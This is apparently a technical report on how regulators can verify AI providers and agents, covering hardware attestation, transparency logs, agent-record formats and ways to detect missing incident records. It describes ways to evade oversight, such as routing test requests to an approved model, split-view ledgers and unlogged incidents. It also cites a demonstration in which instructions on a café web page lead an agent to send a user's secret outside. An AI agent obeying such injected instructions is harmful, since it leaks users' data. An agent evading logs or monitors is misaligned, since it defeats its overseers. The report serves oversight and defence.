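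| A single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The paper's abstract reports an overhead below 11% for common operations. The paper calculates overhead as a share of the total time, which makes it look smaller. The single prompt took three times as long, but its overhead by this method is 66%. Hashing the 15-gigabyte model took almost all the extra time, and producing the signed evidence took less than a second. A server that hashes its weights once at startup would avoid most of this delay.

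The evidence identifies the dataset but doesn't show what is in it. If the regulator wants to know whether the training data contained illegal images, somebody still has to search the data, or run a search program inside a TEE and attest to its result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its secret inputs. A provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and then prove that an answer came from those weights. The verifier would have to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not a chip manufacturer or the people with access to the server. Some efficient schemes also need several parties to carry out a setup procedure honestly.

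The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the time they take. A TEE adds a roughly constant percentage to the running time, whereas Imamura notes that the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof grows with the complexity of the computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network much smaller than a modern language model. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs for running a model as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. *FlashProve-Next* is aimed at commercial language-model services, so some researchers evidently think the problem may be solvable.

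For now, TEEs are more practical for large audits and training runs. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to small computations where the parties can't agree on hardware to trust. They also leave some of the same gaps. For example, a proof that one answer came from the approved model doesn't cover answers for which the provider made no proof.

### What the regulator has to trust

Evidence from a TEE is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and the regulator can check some of them more easily than others.

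Attestation relies on the manufacturer's signing keys being secure. NVIDIA writes a private key into each GPU during manufacture and says that it never exposes the key to software. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign false evidence, and the manufacturer could do the same, by choice or because a government forced it to. A regulator has no practical way to rule this out. Using a GPU also means trusting a second company, because the GPU's protection works only with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own protection, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

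The firmware must also be up to date, which is easier to check because the evidence normally includes the version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that an attacker who controls the host machine's software could exploit. A TEE is supposed to stop such attackers. AMD has released fixes, and the regulator's verification policy should require them.

Updates can also invalidate old audits. Imamura notes that when a manufacturer revokes a firmware version, evidence signed under that version no longer passes verification, and someone has to repeat the computation on an updated machine. The evaluator in the regulator's case should therefore keep its test code and data, and the provider should keep the March weights.

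Somebody also has to understand the code behind each measurement because, as Imamura stresses, the hash of a secret program reveals nothing about what the program does. Providers can publish the server program or show it to a reviewer whom the regulator trusts, but they can't do the same for the GPU's code. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the GPU's kernel module, part of its driver, was the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later security study, calls the system proprietary and "difficult to inspect". The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but this doesn't replace an independent review of the firmware.

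The weakest assumption is that nobody with physical access to the server interferes with it. Research since 2025 has shown that physical access can defeat some of these protections.

Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical access. Intel didn't plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to the same position after further research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Even so, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware fixes for a different flaw that also requires physical access.

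This matters more for AI oversight than for most uses of TEEs. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine mainly worries about the cloud company's software and staff, while a regulator worries about the AI provider. A provider with its own data centre has both physical access to the hardware and a motive to cheat.

Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Imamura recommends running audits on machines owned by a neutral third party, such as a cloud company. That is sensible, but a cloud company with a large investment in the provider wouldn't be neutral. The regulator would need inspections, seals or cameras as well as attestation for servers in the provider's own buildings.

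Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar conclusion about the oversight of deployed AI in general. Of 20 mechanisms, 15 rest on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari considers them ready only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

### Training runs and services on several clouds

Nobody has shown how to attest a frontier training run from start to finish. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on one GPU. Their method of hashing datasets would work across many machines, because each machine can hash its own share of the data and a verifier can multiply the results. But they leave proofs of distributed training to future work, including how to verify the large amount of evidence involved and how to handle corrupted machines.

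Hardware protection is expanding but still covers far less than a training cluster. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs. It is also helping to build a site in Japan with 27,500 of the same GPUs, or about 380 racks. A verifier would need evidence from every rack and proof that the racks exchanged data only with each other. Machines also fail and rejoin during a run that lasts months, so the evidence would have to cover every replacement and every saved copy of the model. If a single machine were not attested, it could feed altered updates into the model, and the final hash would look as valid as any other.

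Running a finished model on several clouds is a smaller problem, but it too lacks a standard solution. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud companies that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. A provider that uses several clouds may convert its weights to a different format for each type of chip, and each converted version has its own hash. The regulator would then need evidence that every version came from the model the evaluator tested. The optional preparation stage in Schnabl and colleagues' design provides this evidence for compression, and a similar step could cover other conversions. But compression can change a model's behaviour, so the evaluator should test each version that customers will use.

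Requests may also pass through intermediaries that choose which cloud or model will answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes that services sign statements about the requests and answers they handle. These signed statements can expose an intermediary that secretly rewrites a request, but they don't prove which weights or hardware produced the answer or that nobody added a hidden prompt. A regulator would need both the signed statements and evidence from the machine that ran the model, and no finished standard combines the two.

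## Combining attestation with public logs

Suppose the provider's server sends the regulator fresh evidence containing a launch measurement that begins 7c3e. The signature is valid, so genuine hardware launched software with that hash. But the regulator still needs to know which software the hash identifies. The provider could supply a list of approved measurements, but it could also add an altered build to the list whenever it wanted to use one.

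Making the list a transparency log solves this problem. The provider logs the measurement of every build it approves, and customers' software sends data only to machines whose measurements are in the log. The provider can still run an altered build, but only after leaving a permanent public record of it. With this check, the government gateway described earlier could also confirm which version produced an answer.

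A log entry doesn't show that a build is safe, so someone has to obtain the software, confirm that it produces the logged measurement, and look for faults. This is easiest if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Otherwise the provider could publish clean source code and compile something else, so a careful reviewer has to study the compiled program, which takes much longer.

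A build with a serious flaw stays in an append-only log permanently, so a client that checks only for inclusion will keep accepting it. The client also needs expiry dates or a list of withdrawn builds. The log needs witnesses too, because its operator could otherwise present a split view, showing an altered build to its target and hiding it from everyone else.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for the AI models on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request reaches a server:

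1. Apple records the measurements of each production build in a public append-only log.
2. The user's phone asks for servers, and a load balancer offers a small group that is probably ready. The load balancer doesn't know who the user is.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the server's attested measurements with the releases in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can read it.
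5. A server answers the request and then deletes the user's data.

The servers have no remote shell, the usual tool for sending commands to a distant machine, and they run only code that Apple has signed and the hardware has measured. This means an engineer can't log in and change the software after the phone has checked it. Most servers lack this protection, so evidence from them can go out of date within seconds.

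Apple promised to publish every production build within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it has released the related software updates. Researchers can then compare the build with the logged measurement. Apple also provides tools to run a build on a Mac, modify and debug it, and check the log's consistency (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). According to AppleInsider, the published source code covers only some key components, including the phone software that checks the servers, and its licence permits use only for analysis.

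Under the 90-day allowance, phones may send data to a build that no outsider has seen yet. The log entry still commits Apple to that exact build, so Apple can't publish a cleaner one in its place later. That is probably enough for finding privacy flaws eventually, but a regulator that wants to stop an unsafe model before people use it would have to require earlier access.

PCC is also designed to resist physical attacks, which the makers of most server chips treat as out of scope. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple assumes that an attacker might still break into a few servers, so it tries to prevent the attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to them. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the phone presents a single-use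 credential that proves it may use the service without identifying it.

The same technique could help with AI oversight. A provider that can recognise the regulator's test requests could send them to the approved model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. If the requests arrived through an anonymous relay, the provider could recognise them only by their content.

The main limitation is that Apple designs the server chips, writes and approves the software, and makes the phones that enforce the rule, so outsiders can only watch for misconduct. In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, the browser company that rejects an unlogged certificate is usually not the company that issued it. PCC is therefore strong evidence that the design works at scale, but weak evidence that a company would accept a check it didn't control.

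In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Until then PCC had run only on Apple's own chips, so the extension is better evidence that other AI companies could copy the design. Google Cloud says the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. But Apple said at launch that the new servers would get the full set of protections gradually, over a summer preview period.

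The expansion adds two safeguards. First, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Evidence signed with a key stolen from another Intel machine might look genuine, but that machine wouldn't be in the ledger. Second, attestation of the components that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so one stolen key or dishonest manufacturer isn't enough to fake the attestation.

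### How Google's and Meta's services compare

Google and Meta run similar services. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests from its Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users run AI on private messages, for example to summarise them. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) and *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025, updated October 2026) give technical accounts of the two services.

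| | Apple | Google (November 2025) | Meta (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company logs | Measurements of all code | Hashes of application binaries | Hashes of binaries, models, system prompts, withdrawn items and authorised machines |
| What the user's device checks | The server's measurements match a logged release | The server can use a key that Google controls | The server's evidence is valid, and an outside log has signed for each item |
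| Who can inspect the software | Anyone, for binaries; some source code | Auditors whom Google admits | "Eligible researchers", for binaries |
| Outside scrutiny | Open research programme with bounties | NCC Group, 100 person-days | NCC Group, 115 person-days; Trail of Bits, 12 weeks |

Google's design gave outsiders the least to check. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group at Google's request, explains that the phone trusts a fixed Google key. An internal Google service lets a server use that key only after Borg Prime, Google's central scheduling system, has approved the server's evidence. The phone therefore relies on Google to compare the measurements, and a researcher couldn't repeat the comparison without access to Google's internal systems.

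Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google itself. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. They are right that a chip designer, whether Google or Apple, could always add a hidden channel. But a public log that phones check would at least make a dishonest software build discoverable. Google said in its 2025 paper that later releases would let experts inspect the evidence.

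The review also shows how small errors can weaken a log. Google's instructions identified a set of signing keys by joining three fields with spaces and hashing the result, so the pair of fields "alice bob" and "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" and "bob charlie". The reviewers thought the practical effect was minimal but recommended defining exactly which values the fields may contain. They also found that Google's demonstration data omitted the check that an entry was in the log. They couldn't tell whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security. A regulator should ask about these files, since one of them might switch off a safety monitor.

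Meta's log is the most useful of the three for finding out which model is running. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private but submits their hashes to a log that Cloudflare maintains. Meta's servers check each item against its log signature before loading it and include the signatures in their attestation evidence. A regulator could ask Meta for the weights, hash them and compare the result with the log. Log signatures expire after a period that depends on the type of item, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours, so that old builds can be rejected.

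Meta states in a footnote that Cloudflare's log is "not a Merkle-tree-based transparency ledger". Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare instead of relying on the proofs described earlier, as the security firm Trail of Bits noted in its review. This is still better than Meta running the log itself, because Cloudflare is independent of Meta.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. Several would have defeated the purpose of combining attestation with a log:

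- The evidence had no guarantee of freshness.
- Clients didn't enforce the log's separate sections for different kinds of item, so a signature for one kind might have passed for another.
- Nobody outside Meta could reproduce the server image, which made independent review harder.
- The servers running the models didn't verify the GPUs' evidence.
- Nothing tied the evidence to machines that belonged to Meta.

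CyberInsider reports that Meta fixed most of the 28 findings before launch, and Meta's current paper describes checks for freshness, log sections, GPUs and machine identity. The findings are good evidence that a service with genuine hardware, valid signatures and a public log can still prove very little if its client skips a comparison. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a second review, of the message-summary feature. CyberInsider describes its verdict as positive, with warnings about critical dependencies. Google and Meta paid for the reviews of their own services, but the reviewers reported serious faults.

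### A format for describing transparency

Comparing the three services takes hours because each company describes its design differently. Google has proposed a common format to the IETF. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, define the Transparency Metadata Interchange Format (TMIF), a signed JSON file in which a provider lists the parts of its system. For each part, the file names a threat, describes the protection against it, links to supporting material and gives the protection one of five transparency levels:

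1. The binary is public.
2. Outsiders can also run the binary.
3. The source code is public.
4. Outsiders can also rebuild the software reproducibly from that source.
5. A formal proof of its security properties is available.

The system's overall level is the level of its weakest protection. In the draft's example, protection for data in transit is at level 4 but protection against altered code is at level 2, so the system is at level 2. The provider assesses itself, and an evaluator then checks the links and applies its own scoring.

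By Google's definitions, PCC appears to reach level 2, since Apple publishes binaries that researchers can run but only some of the source code. Google's own service, as Google described it in November 2025, wouldn't reach level 1, because Google published hashes but not the binaries. Meta would also fall short, since it releases binaries only to researchers it considers eligible.

TMIF's Level 3 requires public source code but no public binary, so a provider could score higher than Apple by publishing code that it doesn't run. Attestation and a log would expose that, but no level requires either, and a provider can mention them only in a protection's description or links. A regulator could use TMIF to summarize a provider's claims, but shouldn't treat a high level as proof of what the servers are running.

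### TRACE records for AI agents

A log of approved builds describes the software, but not what an AI agent did with it. Agents usually keep their own records, and in any such self-report, Sokolov writes, "the witness is also the suspect". If somebody swaps the model or disables a filter, the agent's software can still sign a record that shows nothing wrong. Sokolov suggests judging separately whether somebody authorised each action and whether the hardware evidence matches the approved system. The second check would catch an authorised action on a machine that doesn't match, which a signed record alone would miss.

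Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an attempt to put both kinds of information into one file. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. Its main fields are:

| Field | Contents in the sample |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of hardware, and its measurement |
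| Policy | Hash of the agent's rules, and whether the system enforced them |
| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the list of tool calls, and their number |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and its hash |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and its result, "affirming" |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public log |

The record is an Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) with TRACE's own profile. The log entry uses the SCITT design from RFC 9943, and the project runs a public Merkle tree registry for these entries. The verifier's result follows the AR4SI and EAR drafts, which the IETF hasn't finished.

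A regulator should read three of the fields with care. The sample record lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish. A company that uses the model over the internet can't hash the weights itself, so it would have to copy the hash from Anthropic, and the measurement of its own server wouldn't confirm that hash. The tool transcript field holds only a hash and a count, so an auditor still needs the transcript itself to learn what the agent did. The runtime field holds the measurement but not the hardware's signed evidence, so a reader who receives only the sample record has to trust the verifier named in it.

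The sample also contains a date error, with an issue time in June 2025 and a log link from June 2026. This doesn't affect the format, but a good verifier should reject a real record with that mismatch.

Even when a record is correct, no field in the sample shows whether the agent's decisions were right or lawful, or contains the model's reasoning.

### Who is behind TRACE

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body in Abu Dhabi, as the other developers. TII (2026) instead describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four organizations as founding collaborators.

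Most of these organisations would profit if customers or regulators required hardware evidence. AMD and Intel sell the processors, and Microsoft rents out machines that use them. This doesn't make the format bad, and chip makers are well placed to explain what their evidence means, but nobody with an interest in cheaper methods helped to write it. The Linux Foundation has promised neutral governance, though it also has business ties with OPAQUE. The two jointly hosted the June conference where TRACE debuted, according to the Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026 Schedule Showcases Next Era of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

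It was also unclear in August which group would do the technical work. In June the project planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, but the August announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) as host. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements.

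The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software in ten weeks from PyPI, the main library of Python packages. This isn't a count of users, because automated systems often download a package again each time they test or rebuild a program, and mirrors copy packages that nobody may ever run. It also doesn't show that any company produced a TRACE record for a real agent, or that any auditor relied on one. The number of organisations with entries in the public registry would be much better evidence of adoption, as would a second implementation from outside the project.

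### Drafts on agent conversations and decisions

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format that, unlike TRACE, records the conversation itself. The format lists each message, tool call, tool result, piece of written reasoning and system event. Each entry can include its own identifier and that of the entry it followed, so a reader can reconstruct the order even if the agent split its work into branches. A record can also list the files the agent changed. The operator signs the whole record with COSE, the signing format that SCITT services accept.

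This is more useful to an investigator than TRACE's hash and count. If an agent had permission only to read files but changed a production system, the record would include the tool call. The format also allows extra fields almost everywhere, so companies can convert their existing logs without losing data. But this means two companies can both follow the format and still put important details in different places.

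A signature can't ensure that a record matches the conversation that took place, so Birkholz and colleagues propose adding remote attestation of the recording system. They also acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the tool calls, especially where the tool's owner has a separate log.

Birkholz and Steele, two of the draft's three authors, also helped write the SCITT standards it relies on, so they have a professional interest in seeing those standards used. A working copy by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) credits the session-record part to XOR, the organisation that hosts the copy on its web pages.

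*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) is more ambitious and less concrete. It divides the problem into layers for keeping records intact, describing each decision, and assigning responsibility between organisations, and matches these layers to existing work. For example, SCITT would store the records, and remote attestation would describe the machine that wrote them. VAP also recommends regularly publishing the log's top hash in an outside system, such as a timestamping service, so that the log's operator can't secretly rewrite its history.

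VAP defines no file format or programming interface, leaving the details to separate profiles for fields such as medicine and finance. A regulator therefore couldn't test whether a company complies with VAP. The draft's example of a profile is the VeritasChain Protocol for algorithmic trading, also by Kamimura. Kamimura works for the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which would benefit if VAP became the common framework. The organisation's name gives the draft no extra standing at the IETF.

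Kamimura's draft also claims too much for Merkle trees, treating inclusion and consistency proofs as a way to show that no records are missing. These proofs can reveal that an operator removed a record after logging it, but they can't reveal a record that the operator never logged.

Competing formats are still appearing. *The Testimony Record*, another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a format for recording what an automated system believed, what evidence it had and what it tried to do. A provider that adopts any of these formats now may have to convert its records later, so it should also keep the original logs.

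| Proposal | Formal status | Backers and their interests | Implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMIF | Individual Internet-Draft, version 01, intended to be Informational; expiry date 5 December 2026 | Google, which runs a service that the format would describe | The draft names none |
| TRACE | Version 0.1, a developer preview at its June 2026 launch; with the Linux Foundation since August | OPAQUE, AMD, Intel and Microsoft, which sell confidential computing; TII, which contributes cryptography | The project's own; no independent one known |
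| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Individual Internet-Draft, version 00, intended for the standards track; expiry date 29 August 2026 | Two authors of the SCITT standards, and XOR | No independent one known |
| VAP | Individual Internet-Draft, version 01, intended to be Informational; expiry date 22 January 2027 | VeritasChain Standards Organization, which has its own trading profile | None possible without a profile |

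## Showing that no record was left out

The regulator's remaining question is whether it has seen every incident record. Signatures, transparency logs and attestation help much less with completeness than with the questions about the model and the monitor.

### Five incidents and four entries

Suppose the provider has five serious incidents in November. It registers reports on four of them and leaves out the one on 14 November:

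```
Date        3 Nov    9 Nov    14 Nov   21 Nov   28 Nov
Incident    A        B        C        D        E
Log entry   1        2        none     3        4
```

Each of the four reports in the log has a valid inclusion proof, and each checkpoint is consistent with the one before it and has been countersigned by independent witnesses. A provider that had only incidents A, B, D and E would produce the same log, so the log can't show that incident C happened.

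Because issuers can choose which statements to register, RFC 9943 advises relying parties to accept a statement only if they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust. This works for documents that the provider wants to use. If a buyer demands a logged evaluation, the provider has to log it to win the contract. But a provider doesn't need to show an incident report to sell anything, so the advice gives it no reason to register report C.

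Some designers do not try to solve this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logger for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Several partial remedies exist, and each depends on an assumption the regulator should check.

### Sequence numbers

If a system numbers every incident as it happens, a regulator who receives reports 1, 2, 4 and 5 can see that number 3 is missing and ask for it. The provider must not be able to choose the numbers. If its staff number the reports when they file them, they can leave one out and number the other four 1 to 4, with no gap. The numbers have to come from a component that every event passes through and that the provider can't reset.

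Checking for gaps in the numbering also doesn't reveal events missing from the end. If the provider withholds D and E, the remaining numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap. The regulator therefore also needs a reliable statement of the latest number.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated how well sequence numbers work when an AI agent's logs lose records by accident. The method estimated the total number of actions, allowing for records lost at the end, and gave a 95% range. The range contained the true total in 94% of runs when records disappeared independently, in none when they disappeared in blocks of 12, and in 0.2% when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers.

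### Regular checkpoints

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes that providers keep their log entries private but publish checkpoints on a schedule they have announced. If a provider promises a checkpoint every hour, a missing one is a warning sign. The provider can also prove that it has handed over every entry between two positions in the log, so an auditor can tell whether any in that range were left out.

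The schedule makes it harder for the provider to delay logging an incident until it sees whether the incident becomes public. Suppose the provider leaves incident C out of the log until a newspaper reports it on 20 November. The provider can still add a report, but the earlier checkpoints prove that the report wasn't in the log before then. If the newspaper never finds out, C stays hidden. The method assumes that the provider logs each event when it happens, and Mih acknowledges that checkpoints can't show that a company logged all its records or that it has no second log.

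### Comparing records with someone else's

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of important action and comparing the two sets of records in both directions. An AI provider's logs could be compared with several outside records, though each has a blind spot:

| Outside record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or electricity bills | Much more computing than the logs explain | A few missing requests |
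| A network operator's traffic counts | Traffic that the monitor's log doesn't explain | Single requests, because one encrypted connection can carry many |
| A customer's own copy | The exact request or answer missing from the log | Requests from customers who kept no copy |
| Complaints and insurance claims | Incidents that the provider didn't report | Harm that nobody traced to the model |

These comparisons depend on the other party being independent of the provider and keeping accurate records. They can show that nothing is missing only if the outside record also covers every relevant event, though a partial record can still catch some omissions.

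Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Say the provider's log contains 80 incidents, customers complained about 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The log contains 80% of the incidents customers complained about. If it also contains 80% of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists cover 90 of them, so about 10 are on neither.

The estimate is valid only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Theodoro tested the method on a live system whose logging components crashed and restarted. Comparing the activity logs with a record of the system's final state gave a range that contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, after excluding 23 runs with technical faults. Comparing only the two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, gave a range that contained the true total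 in 10 runs.

The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The range then contained the true total only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. A provider that hid its worst incidents would deliberately create this kind of bias. A regulator could use the method to estimate accidental losses, but not to rule out concealment.

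### Receivers that reject unlogged actions

Chrome gets certificate authorities to log certificates by rejecting unlogged ones, and the recipient of an AI agent's action could likewise reject unlogged actions. For example, a bank could refuse an agent's payment unless it came with a log receipt.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a gateway that checks incoming messages and signs a receipt for each one it admits. Rejected messages got no receipt, but ten of them already had log entries. So an auditor can't treat a log entry as proof that the receiver accepted the message.

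*Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further by having the receiving service write and sign the record, so the agent's operator can't leave it out. Both designs assume that the receiver doesn't collude with the sender. They also work only for actions that need another party's cooperation, which excludes a provider's decision not to file an incident report.

### What a crash can erase

Records can also go missing by accident. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, a study from August 2026, examines software that checks AI requests against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. If the software answers before the record has reached permanent storage, a crash can erase the record of a decision that somebody has already acted on. The remaining log still passes every check.

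The study measured the cost of preventing this on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four parallel threads and 2,048-byte prompts:

| Method | Typical delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Check the policy, keep no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Sign a record, but answer before storage confirms it | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Wait for storage to confirm the record, then answer | 16.0 ms | About 242 |

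A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a model's answer, but the limit of 242 requests per second is a bigger problem. Adding threads didn't raise the limit, because each record had to wait for the one before it. A large AI service would need many logs in parallel, and the regulator would need a list of them so that the provider couldn't leave out an entire log.

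Each receipt shows whether the record had reached storage. A customer who keeps the receipt can later ask the provider to produce the matching record. But the study doesn't cover requests that bypass the software, and a provider that controls the signing key could still omit records from a batch before signing it.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a similar system under 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that it confirmed records before storing them. Crashes erased seven decisions over five runs, and the hash chain still passed its checks every time. This is good evidence that storing the record first protects against accidents, although all the tests ran on one laptop and assumed an honest operator.

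The log also contained 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every recorded action happened. A regulator should check what the software does when it can't write a record. By default, Shaw's system lets the action go ahead and notes the gap. Customers have to choose a stricter setting to block the action instead.

### CORDE and the "confine or declare" rule

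Attestation can hold a dishonest operator to the same order of events, because the operator can't change the software without changing its measurement. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that does this for AI agents handling private data.

CORDE's rule is "confine or declare". A user's data stays inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) unless the software first declares the disclosure by recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. If an agent needs to search the web, for example, it follows these steps:

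1. The inference service, which runs the model and the agent in one TEE, sends a declaration containing the search query to the ledger service in another TEE.
2. The ledger service adds the declaration to its log and confirms that it has done so.
3. The inference service sends the query to the search engine. Without the confirmation, it sends nothing.

A declared disclosure can still be unsafe. In a demonstration, instructions on a café's web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer mentioned only the café's opening hours, but the user could find the request and the secret in the log.

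Attesting both the inference service and the ledger service doesn't prove that the user sees every record, because a provider could run two copies of the genuine ledger software. This would create a split view, in which the inference service writes to ledger A while the user reads ledger B, which lacks an entry the provider wants to hide. Both copies would pass attestation because they run the same approved software, and each log would be intact.

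CORDE prevents this by limiting each inference service to one ledger key. Each ledger creates its own key pair inside its TEE, so two copies of the software have different keys. Before the user sends any data, the service identifies its ledger key over an attested connection. When the user later reads the log, the response must be authenticated with that same key, so Ledger B would fail the check.

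Saved conversations create another loophole, because a second inference service could open one and report its disclosures to a different ledger. To prevent this, the ledger holds the encryption key for saved conversations and releases it only to inference services tied to that ledger.

CORDE also lets users detect entries missing from the end. The ledger numbers each user's declarations and signs the latest number along with a fresh random value from the user. If the latest number is 40, the user knows to expect every declaration from 1 to 40.

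CORDE increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, in a test by Shiina and colleagues. Their agent attempted 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify, and solved the same number with and without CORDE. It made an average of 18.5 tool calls per task, and CORDE had to declare each one. The agent used the open model Qwen3-32B, which ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud with the GPU's confidential mode on.

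The percentage is so low partly because the model was slow. The declarations took about 0.8 seconds per task, so with a model ten times faster they would add about 5% to the running time, which would still be a small delay in exchange for a reliable log.

The researchers also compared the log with an outside record. The server that received the agent's tool calls counted 13,402 of them, and each matched exactly one declaration. This is better evidence of completeness than any check of the log alone, though it covers only these test runs.

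**What it assumes.** CORDE's protection depends on several conditions:

- The TEE hardware must be secure, which is doubtful if the provider has physical access to it.
- Somebody trustworthy must have reviewed the software. An automatic checker covers the agent's main code, but not the model server or the parts that communicate with the outside.
- The login system must identify users correctly.
- The provider must care about being caught. It could declare a message in a code that only it can read, and the log would show that something left but not what.

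CORDE also doesn't guarantee that the log will survive. If too many of the ledger's machines crash, the log may become unreadable, and the user sees only an error. A provider could destroy an awkward log and call it an accident. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as itself a finding, and a regulator could also penalise the loss whatever its cause.

The regulator could ask the provider to use the same design for its safety monitor, so that the server must log every alert before it sends an answer. That would cover alerts on attested servers, but not those on a separate server that the provider runs without attestation.

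### A draft on recording refusals

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes records that would let a provider show that its AI system refused harmful requests. The draft cites the Grok images as a case where outsiders could not check whether the safeguards worked.

The system records an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check. It then records exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. An auditor checks that the totals match:

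```
attempts = refusals + generated answers + errors
```

The draft calls this the "completeness invariant". To test it, suppose five requests arrive and the system answers the fourth with an illegal image. The provider has four options:

| What the provider records for request 4 | Attempts | Outcomes | Do the totals match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt and a generated answer | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| An attempt but no outcome | 5 | 4 | No |
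| Nothing | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| An attempt and a false refusal | 5 | 5 | Yes |

"Completeness" is a misleading name for the check, because it catches a provider that logs only half of the event but not one that logs nothing or lies about the outcome. In the August version of the draft, Kamimura wrote that recording the attempt first "prevents selective logging". The October version withdraws that claim and states that the method can't detect a request if the system never registered an attempt.

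Regulators shouldn't rely on this draft yet. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and Kamimura knows of no implementation outside the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which published the draft.

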